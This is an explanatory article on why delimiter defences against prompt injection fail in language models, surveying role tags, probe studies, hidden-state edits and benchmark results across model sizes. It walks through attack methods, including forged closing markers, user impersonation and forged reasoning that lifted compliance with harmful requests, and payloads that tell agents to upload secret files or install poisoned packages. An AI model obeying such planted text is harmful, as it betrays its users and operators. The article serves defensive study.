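# Why delimiters sometimes fail to stop prompt injection, and how failure varies with model size and age

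## What a delimiter defence is and what it asks of the model

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. An attacker plants instructions, called the payload, in text that the software will pass to the model, and the model follows them although neither the software's operator nor its user gave them. The simplest defence, a delimiter defence, puts markers around the untrusted text and tells the model to treat whatever is between them as data and not act on it. This often works, but it sometimes fails because of the form in which the model gets its input.

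### One sequence of tokens

A tokeniser first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses this list of integers to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again. Chat products use the same loop. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes a conversation, with all its turns and speakers, as "still just a sequence of tokens".

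An application fills that list from several sources. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its open gpt-oss models, uses a weather query as an example. The standing instructions come first, then the user's question about San Francisco, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather function, and the temperature that the function returned. All of this forms one string, and the model continues from the end. If the function fetched emails or web pages instead, a stranger's words would be in the same string as the developer's.

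Developers train chat models to do what a text requests, and a request inside a fetched email looks, token for token, much like a request from the user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, put it flatly: under the hood the model has no category of "data" and none of "instructions", only the next token. The post's example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that orders the model to approve it for interview, and the model does. (When a model "obeys" a payload, its output does what the payload requested. The word implies nothing about intent.)

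Security people call the CV case indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and leaves text where the system will pick it up. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something into the chat to override the developer's instructions. Definitions vary. In OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, the attacker is always a third party, and the company likens the attack to phishing. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) includes both kinds, but counts a chat jailbreak as injection only where the user's text impersonates a source with more privilege. Delimiters matter mostly for the indirect kind, because an application can fence off a fetched email more easily than the user's message, which normally contains the request the model should carry out.

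### A summariser, without markers and with them

Suppose a user asks an application to summarise the minutes of a village hall committee. Halfway down, somebody has added a sentence that asks any AI reading the minutes to skip the summary and reply with a limerick about herons.

Without markers, the application writes "summarise the following in three sentences" and pastes the minutes underneath. The list of tokens then contains two requests, one from the developer for a summary and one in the minutes for a limerick. Nothing shows where the developer's words end and the committee's begin, so the model, like a human reader, can only work it out from the meaning.

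To defend against this, the application generates a new string of sixteen random hexadecimal characters for each request and writes it before and after the minutes. It also tells the model that the text between the two copies of the string is a document, which it should summarise without following any instruction inside it. A good reply covers the roof, the fees and the parking, and perhaps mentions that the minutes contain an odd request for a limerick.

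The markers now show exactly where the document begins and ends. They also stop the attacker from forging a boundary, which means including a copy of the closing marker in the payload so that whatever follows seems to come from the developer. The attacker wrote the heron sentence before the application generated the marker's random string, and couldn't feasibly have guessed it, since sixteen hexadecimal characters allow 2^64 combinations, about 18 quintillion. Fixed markers such as triple quotation marks don't offer this protection.

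But the heron sentence is still in the list, and the model has to process it to summarise the document. The rule against following it is also just tokens, earlier in the same list.

Programmers long ago solved a problem that looks similar, SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into, say, a surname field, and a careless application pastes them into its query. Parameterised queries prevent this. The application sends the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs, and the database's parser works out the structure of the command from that text alone. The surname arrives separately and fills the blank as a value. If it contains database commands, the database searches for a customer whose surname matches that text and finds none. No choice of input gets around this, because there is no step at which the database could treat the surname as a command.

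The summariser has no such parser. The same network processes both the minutes and the rule about them, and the rule works only to the extent that training has made the model's output depend on it. The model must follow the rule whatever wording an attacker tries. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. The post still lists markers, including plain XML tags, among the ways to make an attack harder, but warns readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" injection.

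### Willison's objection

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, made the first well-known version of this objection in May 2023. A short course on prompting from DeepLearning.AI, made in partnership with OpenAI, had recommended delimiters to help prevent injection. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, began with the course's own example, a text between delimiters that includes an instruction to write a poem about panda bears. The model summarised the instruction instead of following it, as described in the course. Willison then put a copy of the delimiter inside the text, and the model wrote a panda poem.

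Willison granted that an application could strip out such copies of the markers or use random ones. His last attempt therefore used text that looked like a document followed by its summary and then a new request, and the model responded with another panda poem. Random markers would not have helped, because the injected text didn't include any markers.

Willison's handful of runs on a 2023 model can't give a failure rate, and he didn't offer one, but they are enough to refute the claim that delimiters solve the problem. He also argued more generally that the model receives everything as one list of integers, which flattens any difference between instructions and input, or between text inside and outside the delimiters, and that an attacker has effectively unlimited ways to arrange those integers. This argument shows that there is no guarantee of protection, but it doesn't rule out training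 models so that they rarely obey injected instructions, though people who cite it sometimes assume it does.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan went further, writing in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". Taken literally, this seems too strong, because chat formats do mark token privileges, though nothing in the formats enforces the marks.

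### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

Role tags are special tokens that label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant, a tool or, in some formats, the developer. In harmony, token 200006 opens a message, a header after it names the role, and token 200007 closes the message. The summariser's markers are ordinary characters that anyone who knew them could type. Role tags are harder to counterfeit, because a careful application tokenises a typed imitation as ordinary characters rather than as the special token.

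After tokenisation, however, a role tag is just another integer, and its effect on the output depends on training. The choice of tag is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but their developers used different tags for the user's turn, and Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Ye and colleagues found that models infer a passage's source from its style as well as its tags.

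Developers want role tags to carry an order of precedence, called the instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's and text returned by a tool has no authority of its own. OpenAI (2025) sets out a version of this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, developers, users and soft defaults. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers tool outputs and any quoted or untrusted text, no matter whose message contains it. Developers use delimiters to show the model which text belongs at this level. OpenAI strongly advises them to put outside text in a dedicated block where one is available, and otherwise in a format such as JSON or XML. It warns that without this, the model may find it "extremely difficult" to distinguish a payload from the developer's instructions.

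Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar rule. Claude should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but act on the guidance of the people it works for.

Neither company wants the model to ignore every instruction in a document. A user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature usually expects it to follow the project's README file, which reaches the model as tool output. So OpenAI asks the model to use judgement: ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage. This is another difference from a database engine, which never has to judge whether a surname is a reasonable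 command. Because the model has to make such judgements, attackers can use a persuasive payload, one that gives a reason to comply, such as urgency or a plausible business purpose.

The hierarchy is also a training goal, and results are uneven. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company's production models do not yet fully match the specification. It gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

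### Attack success rate, and what "probabilistic" covers

The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model did what the payload asked. The rate depends on what counts as success. Ye and colleagues gave an agent (a model that can run commands) access to a file of secrets and asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload the file. They counted an attack as successful only when the agent uploaded the file. Counting failed upload attempts as well would have given the same rate or a higher one.

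With a plain fake command from the user as the payload, they measured an ASR of 0–2% on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it was 26%. They ran 100 attacks, so the 26% has a 95% range of roughly 18% to 35%, and a measured 0% is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Small differences between published ASRs are therefore often due to chance.

People who say that delimiters fail "probabilistically" may have any of three things in mind, and it helps to keep them apart.

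One is random sampling. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer can often control. Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one that starts a summary of the minutes and one that starts the limerick, and the summary token scores higher by 2. The limerick token then has a probability of about 12% at temperature 1 and about 2% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always takes the higher-scoring token, so the limerick never begins. Repeating the test then gives the same reply nearly every time, although rounding differences on busy servers can still change the choice when the scores are very close.

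Temperature 0 does not make the model safer in general. If the heron sentence is reworded so that the limerick token leads by 0.1, the model starts the limerick in about 52% of runs at temperature 1 and in all of them at temperature 0. Success also varies with the payload and its context, which includes the task, the document's length, the payload's position in it and the available tools. Willison's panda texts, for example, used different wordings against one application, and some worked. An ASR of 20% at temperature 0 therefore means that about a fifth of the tested combinations of payload and context succeed every time, not that each has a one-in-five chance.

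The remaining variation is between models. The same payload in the same context can fail on one model and work on another, as the figure for gpt-oss-20b suggests, and no temperature setting removes that difference.

### What "smaller" and "older" mean

Many people believe that the weak models are the small and old ones. To test this, we first need to define "small" and "old".

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The makers of many commercial models don't publish this number, so researchers have to rely on product names, such as nano, mini and full in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which only show the order of sizes within a family.

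Even a published parameter count can mislead if the model is a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. The model therefore has both a total parameter count and an active count, which covers only the weights used on any one token. Suppose one model has 120 billion parameters and uses 5 billion per token, while another has 20 billion and uses 4 billion. The first is six times the size of the second by total count but only a quarter larger by active count. Total parameters affect how much a model can store, and active parameters affect how much computation each token gets, but it isn't obvious which matters for resisting a payload. A comparison of model sizes should give both figures where they are public.

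"Older" means released earlier. A model's weights don't change after release, so age itself has no effect, but a model from 2023 and one from 2026 usually differ in training data, size, and how much work their developers put into the instruction hierarchy, all at once. A fair test of size compares models of the same family and generation. Testing age fairly is harder because it requires holding size fixed, and developers seldom release the same size twice with only the safety training changed.

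## Evidence from inside the models on how they judge where text comes from

An attack success rate measures only what a model did. An agent that follows a command hidden in a web page may have processed the command as web-page text and followed it anyway, or it may have processed it as though the user had typed it. The output is the same either way. Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish the two cases by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes the page.

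### How a role probe works

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates a property of a token from its hidden state. The role probes of Ye and colleagues estimate which role tag the token sits under: system, user, assistant, tool, or the tag for the reasoning that some models write before they answer. For a hidden state *h*, the probe computes a score *w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ for each role *r*, then converts the scores into probabilities using softmax at temperature 1.

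Training the probe sets the weights *w* and *b* but doesn't change the language model. A token's "Userness" is the probability the probe gives for the user role. "Toolness", "Systemness" and "CoTness" (from "chain of thought") are the probabilities for the tool, system and reasoning roles.

Ye and colleagues trained their probes on 250 passages of ordinary web text. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in a different one of the five tags, which gave 1,250 sequences per model. Because the copies differ only in the tag, a probe can learn only how the tag changes the hidden states of the words that follow it. Real conversations would have made bad training data because text under a user tag nearly always sounds like a user, so a probe could score well by detecting questions and requests without using the tag. Where a chat format would have placed one role's text later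 in the sequence, the researchers padded the others to match. They kept a probe only if it also labelled real conversations correctly, although its training data included none.

### Conversations with the tags removed or swapped

The first test used a short chat about growing tomatoes, with gpt-oss-20b as the assistant. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. The researchers then deleted every tag. The reasoning still averaged 83%, although a probe that detects only the effect of tags should have had nothing left to detect. Finally, they put the whole chat inside user tags, which were wrong for most of it, and the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% Userness.

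Text that sounds like reasoning shifts the hidden states in much the same direction as a reasoning tag does, and in this chat the style almost completely outweighed the tag. Even a missing space can be a cue. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts immediately after a tag, so its first word has no space before it, and the tokeniser treats "The" with and without a leading space as different tokens. Only the token without the space strongly raised CoTness by itself.

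A single chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 real conversations on four open models. This time they put user-style text inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear.

| Model | Userness, user tag | Userness, tool tag | Toolness, tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
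| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The style of the text mattered far more than the tag. Putting the text under a tool tag instead of the correct one lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points and raised Toolness from at most about 5%. If the tag alone decided, Userness would have fallen to near zero and Toolness would have risen to near 100%.

Position seems to be the strongest cue for the system role. When the researchers inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into a scrambled, untagged conversation, it averaged about 5% Systemness, while untagged text at the very beginning came close to 100%. They tested only gpt-oss-20b, and the result may not hold for other models, because developers train models to handle system prompts in quite different ways.

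### Whether the measured role predicts obedience

To test whether the model's judgement of where text comes from affects its actions, Ye and colleagues reused the agent with a file of secrets and a web page to summarise. They put one fixed command to upload the file into 212 templates, so only the text around the command varied. Some templates stated in plain words that the command came from the user or from a tool, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and 30 gave no hint of a role. The team then ran 1,000 attacks, all on gpt-oss-20b, the model that had been easiest to hijack with a plain fake command.

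The success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% among the attacks with the lowest Userness to 70% among those with the highest. Templates that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% for Userness. An unsupported claim that the text came from the user moved the hidden states towards the region that real user tags produce.

Userness predicts whether an attack succeeds even among templates that claim the same source. Ye and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of success. With the declared role held fixed, Userness (on a scale from 0 to 1) had a coefficient of 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. A rise of 0.1 in Userness was therefore associated with odds of success about 1.8 times as high, and the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 to 2.4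 times. This is better evidence for the theory than the headline rise from 2% to 70%, which might have occurred because templates that name the user are better attacks for other reasons, with high Userness as a side effect.

### Persuasion or impersonation

In practice, a model's own reasoning influences it more than anything the user types, because the model reasons in order to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues exploited this with forged reasoning, which is text that imitates the model's reasoning style and concludes that a request is allowed. They added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and sent them as user messages to six OpenAI models. The models had complied with 0–4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, they complied with about 60% on average, ranging from 17% for the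 most resistant GPT-5 model to over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models. In the web-page attack, forged reasoning raised the success rate to 56–70%.

The researchers then varied the argument in the forgeries while keeping the style the same. Forgeries whose justification was at least plausible succeeded 63% of the time, and those that made permission depend on something silly, such as whether the user owned a dog, succeeded 60% of the time.

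Next, a second language model paraphrased each forgery into ordinary prose, keeping the argument but changing the style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Partial rewrites tested on gpt-oss-20b show which features of the style mattered. Replacing "we" and "us" had little effect (58% success). Replacing "The user", a phrase that often begins this model's reasoning, cut the success rate to 42%, and turning clipped fragments into full sentences cut it to 26%.

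These forgeries still worked when their arguments were absurd, but lost much of their effect when paraphrased. We would expect the opposite if the arguments had persuaded the models, so persuasion is an unlikely explanation. The probes suggest instead that the models mistook the forgeries for their own reasoning. The forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest.

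The same may be true of some ordinary persuasive payloads. A planted note that claims to come from the finance director and demands a transfer by noon gives the model a reason to comply, but it also sounds like someone who normally gives orders. An attack success rate can't separate the two effects, so a test would have to vary the reason and the voice independently, as these ablations did.

This shouldn't be generalised to all persuasion, though. In a longer write-up of the work, Ye and colleagues describe most other jailbreaks as "fundamentally persuasion", which works less well the worse the request is, and they present forged reasoning as the exception. They didn't test urgency or a business purpose, which researchers have studied only through models' behaviour. The paraphrasing model may also have removed some emphasis along with the style, although that is unlikely to explain a 19-point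 drop from replacing two words.

### Perceiving a role and memorising an attack

Ye and colleagues use these findings to support a broader claim about how models resist injection. Following earlier work by Wang and colleagues, they distinguish two ways. With role perception, the model identifies the web page as tool output and so doesn't act on commands in it, however an attacker phrases them. With attack memorisation, the model refuses this request to upload secret files because it resembles many it saw in training. Role perception should carry over to new attacks, while attack memorisation should fail when an attacker finds a wording that training didn't cover.

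The researchers conclude that current models rely on memorisation. They note that a model that has learned to distrust forged reasoning, but can't tell where text came from, must also distrust its real reasoning. They also report that the leading closed models now mostly resist the forgery, apparently because the planted passage doesn't sound like the models' own reasoning. If so, these models still judge text by its style, but more carefully.

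There is good evidence that four open models track roles badly, but weaker evidence that all resistance comes from memorisation, partly because a model could resist an injection without tracking roles or memorising attacks. An agent summarising a web page could reject an upload command because uploading files is irrelevant to the task, no matter who wrote the command or whether training included anything like it. Under OpenAI's specification, models should judge relevance in this way, and a role probe wouldn't detect that judgement.

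Models learn this unreliable method even though a reliable one is available. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the correct rule is simply to find the most recent special token and check which role comes after it, which a two-layer network could do. But in ordinary training data the real tags, the style and the visible formatting all agree, so a model gets the same answers whichever one it relies on. Training therefore doesn't favor the real tags, the only cue an attacker can't fake, and the difference shows only when an attacker makes the cues disagree.

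Edelman and colleagues sort the cues into content (what a message says and how it sounds) and structure (the markers around it, including typed imitations of special tokens). They asked models to identify who had sent a message in a conversation. In some conversations only the content was misleading, and in others fake structure surrounded random, neutral text. Both kinds of cue often fooled every model they tested, but some models relied more on content and others on structure. This qualifies the account of Ye and colleagues, who treat style as the main cue, although their own results with templates that imitate chat formats also suggest that structure matters.

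The mix of attacks used in training matters. In a small artificial setting, Edelman and colleagues trained a model to ignore content-based impostors, and the model became increasingly easy to fool with structure. When they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, against content-based attacks, structural attacks still worked. A developer who tested such a model only with well-written fake requests might wrongly conclude that it had learned to distinguish roles.

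Edelman and colleagues also combined fake content with fake structure in attacks on commercial models in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents do office tasks and some tool outputs contain attacks. They also measured how often each model carried out the same malicious tasks when the real user asked. Claude Opus 5 complied about as often when the request arrived inside tool output (29.7%) as when the user made it (28.6%). Across six models, the planted request worked between 63% and 104% as often as the real one, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio. These attacks were easier than many would be in practice, because the tools passed on the attacker's text without escaping any characters.

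### What changes when researchers edit the hidden state

A probe can show that a simple classifier can extract some information from a hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues varied the text and measured both Userness and obedience, but changing the wording alters many things inside a model at once, and something other than Userness might drive the obedience. A direct test of whether Userness causes obedience would keep the text fixed and change the hidden state.

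Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, did this on small open models, mainly Qwen-2.5-7B. They define role a little differently, by whether the user wants a command carried out or has supplied it as material. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction when it follows "Execute this request" but data when it follows "Summarize this note".

They first trained a probe to separate instructions from data. To keep it from relying on quotation marks, they switched which kind of text mostly had them between training and test. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The probe reached 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation got 0.508. So these models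 represent the difference between an instruction and data, at least when the user's request spells it out. The task in the tool-tag experiment was harder because only a tag marked the text as data.

Yu and colleagues then edited hidden states. They took 100 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. At the last token before the model chose a tool, they replaced one component of the calculator prompt's hidden state *h* with the matching component of the weather prompt's state *h*ᴰ:

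*h*′ = *h* + *P*(*h*ᴰ − *h*)

Here *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the "role direction", the line in hidden-state space from the average state for data to the average state for instructions. The edit never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16 of the model's 28, but it changed the choice in 82–98% of pairs at layers 18 to 22. Swapping everything except the part along the role direction changed it in only 4–7%. A probe can therefore read the role at layers where this edit has almost no effect, which is what the paper's title refers to.

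Both prompts in a pair are real requests from the user, so they don't differ in role. If a swap along the "role direction" can turn a calculator call into a weather call, the direction must carry more than role at those depths. Yu and colleagues claim only that the model is sensitive to the edit.

Actual attacks in AgentDojo gave clearer evidence. Researchers paired runs in which Qwen had obeyed a payload with similar runs in which it had resisted, and swapped the complete hidden states at layer 20. Inserting states from hijacked runs raised the attack success rate of resisted runs to 65.4%, compared with about 6% for random edits. The reverse swap lowered the rate for hijacked runs to 15.2%. The hidden state just before the action therefore affects the outcome. But a complete state includes everything the model has computed at that point, so the swap doesn't show that the information about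 role caused the change.

Isolating the role direction nearly eliminated the effect. At layer 20, this direction predicted fairly well which runs had been hijacked, with an AUROC of 0.727. But pushing hidden states back along it at the same layer, in a separate set of attacks, only lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 34.6% to 33.8%, no better than a random push. Pushing along a direction computed from hijacked and resisted runs in the same environment, an imitation of the chat service Slack, cut ASR to 21.2%. Llama showed the same pattern.

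This is the most serious difficulty for a simple causal story in which a payload succeeds because the model mistakes it for an instruction. The role direction predicted success and had no grip on it. It isn't a refutation, because the direction came from artificial prompts about sums and notes, measured something other than Userness, and might just fit badly in long agent runs. Even the directions that did work were narrow. One that cut attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% did almost nothing against attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory, and on Llama a fixed direction gave no protection against attacks that adapted to it. (The same paper includes a scan of several model sizes, which belongs with the other comparisons of size.)

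### The re-test on newer models

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested role probes and four rival methods on two more recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless documents for each model. If role confusion helps attacks succeed, a role probe should distinguish successful attacks from harmless text better than it distinguishes failed ones, and it did on both models. On Qwen, the probe's AUROC was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On Gemma, the gap was much smaller, 0.802 against 0.757.

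This is support from a separate team, but it isn't a strict replication. Gupta and Tembey measured Systemness instead of Userness, put the untrusted text in the user's message instead of a tool output, and call their adaptation exploratory. They also strengthened some failed attacks by adding a line that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, which could raise both Systemness and the chance of success. However, only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen included such a line, compared with 234 of the 569 on Gemma, so it can't account for much of the larger gap on Qwen.

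A signal based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to compute the next one, did better than the role probe. A method called Attention Tracker measures how far attention at the end of the prompt has shifted from the trusted task to the untrusted text. Its AUROC for successful attacks was 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. Role confusion may be one reason for the shift, but nobody has shown this, and a vivid or well-placed payload might attract attention without sounding like a user.

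Some methods showed the opposite pattern. PIShield, a probe trained to detect whether an injection is present, scored 0.898 on Qwen for attacks that failed and only 0.637 for attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy both to detect and to reject. They also cite Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which a Qwen3-8B agent had encountered an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, the agent explicitly recognised the risk in its text but still took an action that did nothing to defend against it. The model had identified the danger but did not act on that information, so these cases don't look like errors about where the text came from, and better role perception alone would not have been enough.

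### A toy calculation

Log-odds help show how the same payload can barely affect one model and defeat another. The figures here are illustrative, not measured from any model. Let *L* be the log-odds that the model obeys a planted command, so the probability that it obeys is 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

Suppose *L* is 0 with no defence, which gives the injection a 50% chance of succeeding. A rule that tells the model to obey nothing between the markers lowers *L* by 3, which reduces the chance to 5%. The attacker then adds a persuasive cue that raises *L* by 2, to −1, and the chance rises to 27%.

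If the same rule contributed only −1 in another model, the chance would be 27% without the cue. With the cue, *L* would be +1 and the chance would be 73%. The cue is equally strong in both models, but it adds 22 percentage points in the first and 46 in the second. In a third model, where the rule contributes −6, the cue raises the chance from 0.2% to 1.8%, which would be hard to detect in a test with 100 attacks.

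A cue worth +2 is plausible, because in the regression on gpt-oss-20b, a rise of one third in Userness was associated with a change of about that size.

The sum assumes that the rule and the cue act independently, but impersonation would break that assumption. If the cue makes the model take the planted text for the user's own words, the rule about text between the markers no longer applies to it. In the first model, the −3 then disappears, and the chance of obeying returns to 50%, even before counting any reason to obey that the payload contains.

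## Tests of delimiters against fixed payloads

In the toy calculation, we assumed a value for the effect of the rule against obeying text between the markers. Researchers estimate the actual effect by running the same attacks with and without the markers and comparing success rates. Most of these tests are static, meaning that the researchers fix the payloads before choosing a defence, so the attacker can't adapt the attack to it.

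### Spotlighting

In March 2024, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft published a well-known early test in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They used the term "spotlighting" for three ways of marking untrusted text. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey the marked text.

Delimiting puts one symbol before the document and another after it. Datamarking inserts a symbol throughout the text, usually in place of the spaces, so that "the roof leaks again" becomes "the^roof^leaks^again". Encoding converts the whole document to a format such as base64, which the model has to decode.

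Delimiters mark only the start and end of a document, so a payload in the middle of a long one may be thousands of words from either. Datamarking puts a marker next to every word of the payload.

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation on one payload, which told the model to forget its earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. An attack counted as successful only if it took over the whole reply. If the model wrote a normal summary and mentioned that the document contained an odd request for the keyword, the attack counted as a failure.

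Without a defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded when GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents. A warning in the system prompt not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference. Adding delimiters to the warning cut the rate by about half. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding to 0.0%. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

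Hines and colleagues nevertheless advised against plain delimiters. An attack success rate of 30%, half the original 60%, is still high, and datamarking is nearly as easy to implement. They also argued that developers should assume attackers have read the system prompt and can therefore write the closing delimiter into the payload.

Datamarking has a similar weakness if the symbol is fixed, and it would leave a payload with no spaces unmarked. The paper therefore recommends choosing a new random symbol for each request and placing it at random points between tokens.

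Encoding had the lowest attack success rate, 0.0% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but that model also did much worse on standard language tasks when the text was in base64. GPT-4 did about as well with base64 as without it on most of those tasks. Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models. The 0.0% is hard to interpret because some of the protection may have come from GPT-3.5-Turbo's difficulty reading the encoded payload.

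The choice of encoding matters too. If the application uses a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker can submit pre-scrambled text that the application's encoding turns back into plain commands.

The Microsoft team wrote that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. If models judge where text came from largely by its style, as Ye and colleagues found, spotlighting may help because a passage with a caret between every two words no longer sounds much like a user. This is a guess, because the Microsoft team measured only outputs.

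Later papers often test delimiting, the variant of spotlighting that Hines and colleagues advised against. *RAISED* (2026), for example, uses spotlighting as a baseline defence in AgentDojo, the office-task environment, but implements it only as fixed double angle brackets around each tool output. A poor result for "spotlighting" may therefore be no evidence of how well datamarking or encoding works.

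### INFUSE and agents that do real work

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could do real harm, unlike a summariser that only replies with a keyword. Each agent worked through software tasks in an isolated container, one shell command at a time, and came across payloads in files, file names, configuration settings and terminal output. The benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, whose goals include uploading a private key, creating an administrator account and installing a poisoned package. Some payloads are disguised as a required step in the task, such as a fake audit notice requiring the agent to check the cloud credentials before changing any cryptographic code.

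Without defences, the attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across 19 models. To compare defences, the team chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable. They ran five models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-4B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The attack success rate without defences on this harder set was 58.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a defence they call delimiter isolation. It wrapped everything the agent read in markers that named its source, such as "file content", and added a one-line order after the closing marker not to follow instructions from untrusted data. The attack success rate fell on all five models, by an average of 32.5 percentage points, to about 26%.

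Completion of the user's tasks also fell, by 18.3 points on Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 points on GPT-4o-mini. The paper doesn't explain the loss, but an agent that ignores every instruction between markers will also ignore useful ones, such as those in a project's README file.

The 32.5-point figure is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. For four of the five models, the team tested delimiter isolation on only seven of the ten tasks, while the undefended runs for some of these models covered all ten, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of tasks. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to judge which attacks had succeeded. When its judgments were checked against those of human annotators, on a sample that overrepresented hard cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the humans saw the agent comply. The true attack success rates may therefore be higher both with and without delimiters.

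Attack success rates also depend on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks with the same models in the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 succeeded again.

### One developer's test of 13 models

*I Tested Delimiter-Based Prompt Injection Defense Across 13 LLMs*, by a developer who writes as Whetlan, describes a broader but less formal test of about 5,500 cases. The cases and the test software are published as DataBoundary. In each case, Whetlan put a payload in a document of about 1,000 words, wrapped the document in random markers of 128 hexadecimal characters, and asked the model for a summary at temperature 0. The payload was meant to make the model include a particular string, the canary, in the summary. The seven types of payload ranged from a blunt order to ignore all instructions to text that shifts gradually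 from ordinary content into commands.

The models resisted 89.7% of attacks with markers and 60.7% without. The average conceals large differences between models. The post gives these rates of resistance, though not always the rate without markers:

| Model | Without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.6% | 100% |
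| Grok 3-mini-fast | 32% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | not given | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | not given | 79% |
| Kimi | not given | 73.9% |
| Qwen Turbo | not given | 59% |

The markers were redundant for the two Claude models. On Grok 3-mini-fast, about two thirds of the attacks worked without markers and none worked with them. On Qwen Turbo, four in ten worked even with markers. So a developer who measures the benefit of markers on one model learns very little about their benefit on another.

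Whetlan counted an attack as successful whenever the canary appeared in the output. Under this rule, a summary that quotes a suspicious instruction to warn the reader about it counts as a failure of the defence. Hines and colleagues would have scored the same summary as a success. One of Whetlan's payload types disguises the canary as a validation token, which a careful summary might include as a genuine detail. The test may therefore overstate how often models obey. It can also understate this, as Whetlan points out, because it doesn't count payloads that slant the summary without producing the canary.

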